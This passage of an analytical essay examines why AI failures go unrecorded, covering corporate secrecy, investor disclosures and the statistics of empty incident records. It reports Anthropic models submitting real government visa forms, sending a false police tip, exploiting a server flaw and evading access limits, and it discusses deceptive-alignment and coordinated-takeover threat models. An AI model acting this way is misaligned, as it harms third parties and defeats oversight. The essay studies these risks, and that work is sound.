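The company could give the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Suppose the model completed 10% of the tasks described as safety research and 16% of the others. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, that would be 60 fewer successes on the safety tasks, but no one could tell which 60 failures were due to the description. If another model did equally well under both descriptions, the tasks themselves would probably be well matched.

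Such a gap could be a case of goal misgeneralization, or training could have directly rewarded worse work on such tasks, and the gap alone would not be enough to tell which. Either way, someone who read the model's answers one at a time would probably not notice it.

### Hidden benefits

Missing comparisons hide benefits as well as harms. Nobody can name the women whose cancers the Swedish radiologists found only because of the AI. Waymo's comparison with human drivers suggests that its cars prevented injuries, but nobody can name the people who would have been hurt. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where a sepsis alert system was in use. Those studies cover alert systems in general, and hospitals that install them may also be improving care in other ways, but the result makes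 it hard to assume that Epic's alarm did more harm than good.

The objection is right about the overall effect. A missing comparison alone is no reason to think that a system is harmful on balance. Even similar products can have opposite effects. Finlayson and colleagues mention an older mammography program that made radiologists worse at finding cancer because they relied on it too much, whereas the one in Sweden seems to have made them better.

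A system can do a lot of good and still hurt people by generalizing badly, so the objection does not support the view that such failures rarely hurt anyone. Suppose a hospital would have 200 sepsis deaths a year without an alarm and 150 with an alarm that worked as well as it did in testing. After its patient population shifts, it has 170 with the alarm. A trial comparing the alarm with no alarm would correctly show that it saved 30 lives a year, but would not show the 20 extra deaths caused by the shift unless the hospital had also run a trial before the shift or could separate the causes of the drop in performance.

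## What companies know and do not publish

The hospital in that example could look for its 20 extra deaths in its own records, but an outsider could not search those records and might never learn that the alarm had got worse. The organizations that build, run or insure these systems hold most of the evidence about failures in real use.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What an investigator could learn | Usual reason it stays private |
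|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and sensor recordings | Developer or operator | What the system received and how it responded | Trade secrecy, privacy |
| Complaints | Seller or operator | Who was hurt, and how often | Privacy |
| Rollbacks to an older version | Developer | When a fault appeared, and after which change | Trade secrecy |
| Internal reviews | The company and its lawyers | What the engineers think went wrong | Legal privilege |
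| Insurance claims | Insurer and customer | How much a failure cost | Contracts |
| Targeting records | Armed forces and contractors | What the software displayed before a strike | Military classification |

Rollbacks are especially informative. If a lender returns to last year's model after a month of strange refusals, someone there has probably compared the two versions and found the new one worse, but the lender doesn't tell the refused applicants.

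### How the evidence stays private

A regulator can have a full account of an accident that the public may not read. A company can treat information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it. When a US agency demands such information, the company can ask the agency to withhold it under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records. Tesla did this for data on eight crashes in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). In another letter to the same regulator, Tesla asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity".

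Settlements also keep evidence private. The injured person accepts money and promises not to discuss the case, and the company's documents never come out at a trial. This may suit both sides, but the next person hurt by the same fault has to build a case without that evidence.

Some reporting systems are confidential by design. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

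The military classifies the records that could settle what Maven did before the strike on the school in Minab. It has a good reason, since a targeting log could show an enemy how to avoid being found. But classification also gives the organization under investigation a lot of influence over what the public learns.

### Tesla's crash narratives

Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving", steer and brake while a human supervises. US carmakers must report a crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, if one of these systems was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was injured or killed or a vehicle needed towing.

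Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). It has blacked out the description of what happened in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of theirs.

Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the road was inside the system's approved operating area. Both details would help identify a distribution shift. For example, a crash outside the operating area would suggest that the car had met conditions its developers had not prepared it for.

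The Washington Post sued for the records. A federal judge mostly sided with Tesla and NHTSA, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge accepted that publishing the narratives and version data would cause competitive harm, but found that NHTSA had not shown this for the operating-area data. In September 2026, five months after that report, Lambert still listed all three among the fields Tesla redacts.

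Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to local news stories using unredacted details such as the city, vehicle and time. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* describes one such crash in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, when a Model 3 crashed at 104 mph and killed its driver. Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was "verified engaged", but no police statement or news report about the crash had mentioned it. A volunteer who read the local paper would have had no reason to submit the story to an AI incident database.

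In two other fatal crashes, Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons and that the Dutch regulator's file is also closed to the public. Tesla was still redacting information in mid-October, when Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) described a crash that killed a man in New Jersey.

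Tesla has also reported some crashes late. NHTSA opened an audit after finding numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

Tesla has been more open about its driverless taxis, whose crashes it reports under separate rules. For most of a year it was the only driverless operator to withhold every crash narrative, but Electrek reported that it released all 17 in May 2026. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault, though Electrek found a few concerning.

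Lawsuits can also expose evidence. In 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which is hostile to Tesla, accuses the company of trying to hide crash data from the court.

### What Cruise left out

Readers can at least tell that Tesla's reports omit information, whereas regulators could not tell that the account they received from Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in driverless taxis, was incomplete.

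On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Leaving out the dragging changed who seemed to be at fault. A human driver had caused the first collision, so an account that ended when the Cruise car first stopped would have made the company look mostly unlucky. But Cruise's software caused the dragging. It mistook the crash for a side impact and pulled over, which would have been reasonable after a side impact. The training data probably included few examples of a person trapped under the car, so the dragging may well have been a generalization failure.

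California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and *Whose Risks Count?* records that the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small next to the billions General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

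Cruise's omission came to light because the car had recorded video and regulators eventually saw all of it. A lender that left similar facts out of its account of a faulty model would be much less likely to be found out.

### Warnings to investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must also describe material risks in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether real AI incidents fit the risks that companies had described.

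The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They could match 1,901 of the incidents to filings from both before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked whether the company had warned about each incident's type.

| When the company warned about that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
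|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Even for the incidents in the first row, companies mostly disclosed the type of risk rather than the incident itself. If a carmaker warns that driver assistance could cause accidents, every later accident of that kind counts as covered. Tesla, for example, had already warned investors about the type of risk behind 93% of its incidents, yet it withholds nearly all of its driver-assistance crash narratives.

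Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In the 845 cases in the first row, the company had already given a warning. In 88% of these, its next filing repeated the old text or changed it without adding anything about that type of risk.

The researchers checked a sample of 94 matches. The warning described the harm in 89 of them, although almost half of those warnings were general sentences about the company's AI as a whole. Even under a much looser test that counted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of the incidents had no such warning.

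Whether a company warns investors about a risk depends heavily on who would bear the harm. Companies had warned about the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot made by Google's owner, Alphabet, told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet had given no such warning. The lost traffic could ruin those sites without visibly affecting Alphabet's profits.

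A company that warns about many risks will predict some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have warned in advance about 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so luck cannot explain the gap between the two categories.

Most generalization failures would count as system failures. The share of system failures without a matching warning fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. But the warnings are written for investors. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the study's broader category of AI safety, failures and limitations, they cover only harm to the company itself. They give investors a rough idea of what to worry about, but are almost useless for counting injuries.

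Many incidents also fall outside this system altogether. Of the original 9,001, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed failures that outsiders would have struggled to trace to the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the best-known one. A model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it.

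It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The non-immigrant visa applications were incomplete. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. An official there said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

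The State Department had received the applications months earlier, but it could not tell from an incomplete form that a language model had sent it. The Philadelphia police also could not tell from a false tip they received in July about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model had sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. In both cases the victim had evidence of the harm but lacked the developer's evidence of what caused it.

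Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the intrusions into other organizations' systems it disclosed earlier that year.

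Those earlier disclosures show how hard it can be for a company to search its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three intrusions but missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done, and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

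The visa applications might be a case of goal misgeneralization, since a practice page that doesn't load is an unusual situation. But training could instead have rewarded models for finishing a task by any available means. An investigator would need the training tasks as well as the transcripts to tell which explanation is right.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it specified no penalty for failing to do so, Curi and colleagues report. Hoefer reports that within days the task force had put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary guidance on such incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic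 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have some good reasons to keep details private. Tesla points out that its submission contains full vehicle identification numbers, which could reveal who was in a crash. Chat logs are even more sensitive. But a company can remove identification numbers and publish the rest of the narrative, or publish totals without any conversations, as OpenAI did with its figures on self-harm.

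Security is a stronger reason for withholding details in some cases. Anthropic did not name the organizations its models had affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. If a model got past a restriction on a government website, a detailed account could help someone else do the same. But withholding these details makes it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement that the cases did little damage.

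The competitive harm from publishing is harder to assess from outside. The court accepted the argument that a rival might learn something from thousands of descriptions of how Tesla's software fails. Tesla's large competitors publish their own crash narratives and evidently consider the risk acceptable, but they have far fewer crashes to describe, so the comparison is not quite fair to Tesla.

Liability gives companies a reason not to document failures at all. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Details that could help other developers prevent a repeat could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove negligence.

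Companies also have some reason to fear that people will misuse raw counts. Lambert, who is very critical of Tesla, thinks its cars have probably driven more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's, so its 85% share of the reports does not show that its system is worse. The reports can also include crashes that the software did not cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

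Although this is a good argument against ranking carmakers by crash counts, it gives little reason to redact the narratives. The public can already see how many crashes Tesla reports, but it needs the narratives to learn which ones were the driver's fault. When Tesla released its 17 driverless-taxi narratives, most of them helped its case.

### Why candid companies look worse

Suppose two developers have the same number of customers. The careful one has 50 incidents a year, finds 80% of them and publishes everything it finds. The other has 200, finds 20% of them and publishes a tenth of what it finds.

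| | Careful developer | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 50 | 200 |
| Incidents the company finds | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents it publishes | 40 | 4 |

The careful developer has a quarter as many incidents as the less careful one but appears to have ten times as many. Journalists will write more stories about the careful developer, and volunteers will submit those stories to the incident databases.

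Readers cannot reliably correct for this by distrusting companies that report no incidents, because some have had none and others have never searched their logs. The secretive developer could also benefit from searching less. If it found only 10 incidents and published one, it would look even safer and have fewer embarrassing documents for a court to demand.

Anthropic was criticized in October after it came forward about a false tip its model had sent. The Philadelphia police criticized the roughly two months the company had taken to detect and report the tip, according to Hoefer, and the White House used the word "fraudulent" about the company. The criticism of the delay was reasonable, but a developer whose model had sent the same tip, and who never looked for it, would have received no criticism.

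Cruise's experience shows that getting caught hiding a failure can cost a company much more than admitting it. Suppose admitting an incident costs $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, while getting caught hiding it costs $100 million. Silence is then cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. The chance is much higher than that after a street crash with video and a victim in hospital, but it may be close to zero for a web form that looks like any other or a loan refusal that nobody questions. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to stay silent about the failures that outsiders are least able to discover.

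Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 securities filing that its public statements on AI regulation and safety could bring heightened government scrutiny, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). The warning concerns the company's policy positions rather than its incident reports, but a lawyer at another developer could easily apply the same reasoning to incident reports.

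## How much silence should change a belief

How strongly an empty public record suggests that a system is safe depends on how likely a harm would have been to enter that record. It is therefore a mistake to treat the record as proof of safety, as some people do, or to dismiss it entirely because "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," as others do.

### What the slogan gets right

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns doctors against misreading small clinical trials. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. It had a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile margin. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were consistent with cure rates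 that differed by up to 20 percentage points.

The same mistake delayed acceptance of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials of such drugs found a significant effect on deaths, but together they showed a 22% reduction.

Read literally, however, the slogan is false. Let H be the hypothesis that a system is dangerous and E the appearance of an injury report. The probability of H before anyone checks the record is a weighted average of its two possible values afterwards:

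P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | no E) · P(no E).

If a report of harm would make a hypothesis more likely, the absence of one must make it less likely, because the current probability is the average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. But the drop can be tiny. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its new alarm is faulty. A faulty alarm would lead to an injury report within a year 90% of the time, and a working one never would. After a year without a report, the chance of a fault is 9%. If a faulty alarm would lead to a report only 4% of the time, the chance falls from 50% to just 49%.

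The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore good advice only about weak tests. Altman and Bland recommend first asking whether "no evidence" means there is no information at all.

### The chance of an empty record

Suppose people use a system N times, each use has a probability r of causing harm, and each harm has a probability d of entering the public record with the right cause attached. This d is the recording probability, the p × q of the earlier formula for visible cases. A single use adds a case to the record with probability rd. If the uses are independent, the chance that none of them does is

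(1 − rd)^N ≈ exp(−Nrd),

where the approximation holds if rd is small.

To compare a dangerous system with a safer one, divide the chance of an empty record under one hypothesis by the chance under the other. This is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' theorem says to multiply the prior odds by it. If the two harm rates are r_D and r_S, an empty record favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of

exp(−N·r_S·d) / exp(−N·r_D·d) = exp(N·d·(r_D − r_S)).

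For example, over 100,000 uses, a dangerous system with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause ten harms on average, and a safer one with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would cause 0.1. The last column assumes that the two hypotheses started out equally likely.

| Recording probability | Chance of an empty record if dangerous | Chance if safer | Silence favours the safer hypothesis by | Remaining chance of danger |
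|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005% | 90.5% | 20,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 95.1% | 141 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 36.8% | 99.0% | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% |

An empty record is nearly conclusive evidence against harm if every harm is recorded, but very weak evidence if only 1% are. At the 6% recording rate that hospital studies suggest for drug reactions, the likelihood ratio would be 1.8 to 1.

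More use can make up for poor recording, because the formula depends on N times d. Ten million uses with 1% recording would again give 20,000 to 1.

Silence also becomes less informative as the harm gets rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which a language model receives 520 prompts designed to produce harmful answers, comparing a worrying model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. If the worrying model fails on 1% of prompts, the acceptable model is about 14 times as likely to pass the test without a failure. If the worrying model fails on 1 in 1,000, the acceptable model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so. Even with 100,000 prompts, a test without failures can double the odds that a model is acceptable only if the worrying failure rate is at least about 1 in 70,000.

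### When nobody knows how good the recording is

The recording probability is usually unknown, though the table treats it as known. Suppose an analyst thinks the record is equally likely to be complete or to contain only 1% of harms. Combining these with the same two harm rates gives four possibilities, each initially with a 25% chance.

| Possibility | Chance of an empty record | Probability after an empty record |
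|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, complete recording | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| Dangerous, 1% recording | 90.5% | 32% |
| Safer, complete recording | 90.5% | 32% |
| Safer, 1% recording | 99.9% | 36% |

When no harm is reported, the chance that the system is dangerous falls from 50% to 32%, and the chance that recording is poor rises from 50% to 68%. Silence is therefore evidence of poor recording as well as of safety.

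The correct likelihood ratio is 2.1 to 1, because a dangerous system with poor recording would make the silence almost as likely as a safe one would. Averaging the two recording probabilities first gives 50.5% and a ratio of 148 to 1, which greatly overstates the evidence. Even an analyst who was 90% sure that the record was complete would get only about 10 to 1, not 20,000 to 1.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts only when we would strongly expect to find evidence. Geologists who study the distant past argue from missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any, and Brewer thinks this is justified because it leads them to investigate related assumptions. We can represent such cases with a small likelihood ratio, so the objection doesn't refute the arithmetic, but Brewer's advice fits AI incidents well.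 When a search of incident records finds nothing, the most useful next step is often to test the records, for example by checking whether they include harms that researchers already know about.

### When dangerous systems leave fewer records

The recording probability may also differ between the hypotheses. A company that is careless about safety may be careless about its logs too, and a system that concealed its own failures would be harder still to catch. If d_D is the recording probability for the dangerous system and d_S the one for the safer system, silence favours the safer hypothesis by

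exp(N·(r_D·d_D − r_S·d_S)).

In the worked example, each harm had a 10% chance of being recorded for both systems, and the ratio was 2.7 to 1. If that chance falls to 1% for the dangerous system only, the ratio drops to 1.09 to 1. At 0.1%, it is exactly 1 to 1, because the dangerous system causes 100 times as many harms but each is a hundredth as likely to be recorded.

Below 0.1%, silence would be very weak evidence of danger. The safer system leaves an empty record 99% of the time, and the more dangerous one could do so at most 100% of the time, so silence could favour danger by at most about 1.01 to 1. In general, silence is strong evidence of danger only if a safe system would probably have produced some reports.

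The careful developer in the previous section published 40 incidents a year and the secretive one published four, despite having four times as many. In any month, the careful developer has a 3.6% chance of publishing nothing and the secretive one has a 72% chance. If a developer must be one of these two, a silent month is therefore 20-to-1 evidence that it is the secretive one. A third developer that hardly ever had incidents would also be silent.

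During the Second World War, Earl Warren, a California official who later became Chief Justice of the United States, called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans an ominous sign because he suspected that saboteurs were waiting to strike together. But the lack of sabotage could not make it more likely that saboteurs existed, because people with no such plans would commit none. If there were saboteurs, it could raise the chance that they were organized, since an organized group might hold back where a disorganized one would not.

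A deliberate search can be much more informative than waiting for reports, if its chance of success depends on whether the system is dangerous. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-teaming campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure is nine times as likely when the model is safe as when it is unsafe. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure is no evidence either way.

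### The rule of three

Often a regulator has no two particular rates to compare and just wants to know how high the harm rate could be. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out a quick way to estimate this, the *rule of three*, in a 1983 medical article. If none of n cases had the harm, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n.

The rule gives the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm. Setting exp(−nr) equal to 0.05 gives nr = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

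With imperfect recording, n uses are only as informative as nd fully recorded ones, so the limit becomes

r ≤ 3 / (nd).

If no harms are recorded in 100,000 uses, the harm rate is at most about 1 in 33,000 if recording is complete, but could be as high as 1 in 333 if only 1% of harms are recorded. The second limit is 30 times the dangerous rate in the worked example. Multiplying the limit on the rate by the number of uses shows that the expected number of harms could be as high as 3/d, where d is the fraction of harms recorded. With 1% recording, that is 300 harms, however many times people have used the system.

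Astronomers make a similar correction. *Limits on the Size and Orbit Distribution of Main Belt Comets* (2011) gives a formula for the upper limit on how common these comets could be after a survey finds none. The formula divides by the survey's "completeness", the equivalent of d, and uses 90% confidence, so the 3 becomes 2.3. Astronomers can study their own telescope's sensitivity, but d is harder to study for an incident database because nobody runs the whole chain of victims, journalists and volunteers that fills it.

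The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and this assumption fails under distribution shift. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false detections among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. It adds that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for new kinds of component.

Suppose the skin-lesion program has analysed 3,000 pictures, and complete records show no harm. The rule then gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the harm rate. But if only 5% of the pictures came from phones, the limit for phone pictures is 2%, because it is based on 150 cases. If phones later supply half the pictures, the overall harm rate could be about 1%, ten times the original limit, and still be consistent with the past results.

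### A limit is not an estimate

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent has had one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's rate, 12 times the old rate. A doctor who used that limit as an estimate would think the new agent riskier than the old one, even though none of the 167 patients had a serious reaction.

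A Bayesian analysis starts from what doctors knew beforehand. Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors expected a reaction rate of 0.15% and were 95% sure it was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected rate is 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.11%. The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs, which is a good reason to state them. Starting beliefs that statisticians consider neutral don't remove this dependence, because different ones give very different limits.

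Using the upper limit to be cautious can lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme with about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance below 2% that she had the disorder. Using the researchers' best estimate of that rate gives about 5%.

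### When there are a few recorded cases

The public record of generalization failures contains a few cases, which are harder to interpret than none. In the worked example, suppose exactly one harm appears in the record. If recording is complete, this favours the safer system by about 200 to 1, because the dangerous one should have produced ten cases. If only 1% of harms are recorded, the same case favours the dangerous system by about 90 to 1, because the safer one would hardly ever have produced a recorded case. Two people who assume different recording rates could therefore read the same news story, both reason correctly, and change their beliefs in opposite directions.

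Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded cases as a hard lower bound on the true number of harms. This is right only if the cases are genuine, and the two deaths in the FDA's reports on AI devices show why someone has to check them.

An upper bound requires knowing how many cases are missing. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use an alarm, and a regulator asks each whether the alarm has injured a patient. Only 600 answer, and 30 of them say yes. The share of hospitals with an injury is 3% (30 of 1,000) if none of the 400 silent hospitals had one, and 43% (430 of 1,000) if all of them did. Without further assumptions, the regulator can say only that the true share is between those two figures.

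| Assumption about the 400 silent hospitals | Share of all hospitals with an injury |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% |
| Their rate is at most twice that of the others | 3% to 7% |
| Their rate is the same as that of the others | 5% |

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using them with AI incident databases and note that the range widens as the unreported share grows. The regulator in the example at least has a list of 1,000 hospitals, whereas an incident database has no such list for most products.

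The narrower answers in the table come from assumptions, not additional data. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), a study of 14 years of FDA reports, assumes that unreported events were much like the reported ones, which is doubtful when dramatic harms are more likely to be reported. When sources disagreed about how many operations took place in a year, the study used the highest number as its denominator, a more cautious choice meant to make its rate a lower bound.

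When the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, and they count not knowing as a finding in its own right.

### The opposite mistake

Concluding from poor recording that the hidden harm must be enormous is as wrong as treating silence as proof of safety. If only 1% of harms are recorded, an empty record is compatible with 300 harms, but also with none. As Eypasch and colleagues point out, a small series of operations has a higher upper limit on risk than a large one, but that does not mean the operation is more dangerous.

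Suppose a regulator gives a system a 50% chance of being dangerous, believes that 10% of harms are recorded, and finds an empty record. In the worked example, the regulator's estimate falls to 27%. If the regulator then learns that only 1% of harms are recorded, the estimate should go back up to 47.5%. It should not go above 50%, because poor recording makes the empty record less reassuring but is not evidence of harm.

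An exception is when poor recording is itself suspicious. If a company switched off its logs the week after a complaint, that would be evidence about the company. But gaps in a database that relies on volunteers and has always missed most harms are not evidence about any particular system.

Evidence of hidden harm has to come from other sources, such as the usage figures and test results that Mengesha and colleagues used for their chatbot estimate.

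Weak evidence can still be a good reason to investigate. Altman and Bland question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. They suggest looking for evidence directly, for example with case-control studies, which compare people who suffered a harm with similar people who did not. Such studies become more important as the possible harm grows more serious and more people are exposed to it. The regulator left with a 47.5% chance of danger should expect about five injuries per 100,000 uses. That could easily justify an audit, even though nobody has reported an injury.

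## What the record says about alignment risk

People disagree much more about what a dangerously misaligned AI would do than about what a faulty sepsis alarm would do, so they draw different conclusions from the same record. Some find it reassuring that language models have shown little serious misbehaviour in years of use. Others think that failures of narrow systems have no bearing on alignment risk, or expect a dangerous AI to hide its goals until nobody could stop it. Since 2026, another group has argued that the record now includes evidence about alignment risk.

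In a 2023 review of the evidence on alignment risk, Hadshar found plenty of specification gaming but no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. Hadshar judged the case for extreme risk concerning but inconclusive.

### Years of use without a disaster

Some people have long feared that AI training rewards a rough stand-in for what people want, so harder training would produce systems that pursue the stand-in at people's expense. Optimists reply that developers have trained each generation of language models harder than the last, and the models have mostly become better at following instructions. They add that researchers can read much of the reasoning models write before acting and have found no plans in it to take over the world.

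The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are among the optimists. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton gives a theoretical argument for part of their view. In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves well during training only because doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. Such a model would need long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation. Wheaton argues that a model can learn what its developers want without either, and that long-term goals are much harder to train. If so, training has a good chance of producing the intended goal first.

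The record supports the optimists' view that training does not usually produce openly hostile models. If it did, hundreds of millions of users would have encountered them, and some cases would have become public even if incidents were recorded very poorly. The record is weaker evidence about models that misbehave only in rare situations, and weaker still about future models that might be able to wait before misbehaving.

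In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees with optimists that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want, but, unlike the optimists, remains very worried about later models.

### Failures of narrow systems

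Epic's sepsis alarm only produces a score. It makes no plans and could not pursue a goal against the hospital's wishes, however badly it performed. If an investigator found that the alarm had harmed 1,000 patients because of a shift in the data, that would be a scandal. But alignment risk concerns competent systems with the wrong goals, so on this view the number of such failures should not change anyone's estimate of it.

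Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take a similar view of AI disasters in general. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that an AI clumsy enough to cause a disaster people could stop would be far less capable than the superintelligence they fear. People might therefore learn the wrong lesson from the disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might conclude that the real danger was misuse and that they should hurry to build better defences.

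This argument is convincing for most of the cases in earlier sections, such as faulty credit models and missed cancers. A biased loan model is a different kind of failure from an AI takeover, and a shortage of documented injuries from loan models is not evidence that advanced AI will be safe. The argument is less convincing if the same weakness in training causes both kinds of failure. It also does not cover language models that work as agents, because they pursue goals over many steps.

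### Why a dangerous AI might leave no trace

In debates about AI risk, a *warning shot* is a failure that does limited harm and alerts people to a larger danger. Hubinger counts only cases where a deployed model causes obvious harm, so a laboratory demonstration would not qualify. Hubinger expects that, by default, there will be no warning shot for deception.

According to this argument, most organizations will use copies of a few advanced models, because training one costs far more than running it. Competitors will imitate whatever training method worked, and developers will use each model to help build the next. The world's AI systems are therefore likely to share the same flaws. A lone deceptive model might act early, because its developer could soon replace it with a model that had other goals. If its likely replacements share its goals, it loses little by waiting, so all the deceptive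 models could hold back until they were able to succeed together.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly conclude that failures might remain harmless until a system is capable enough to destroy the planet. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

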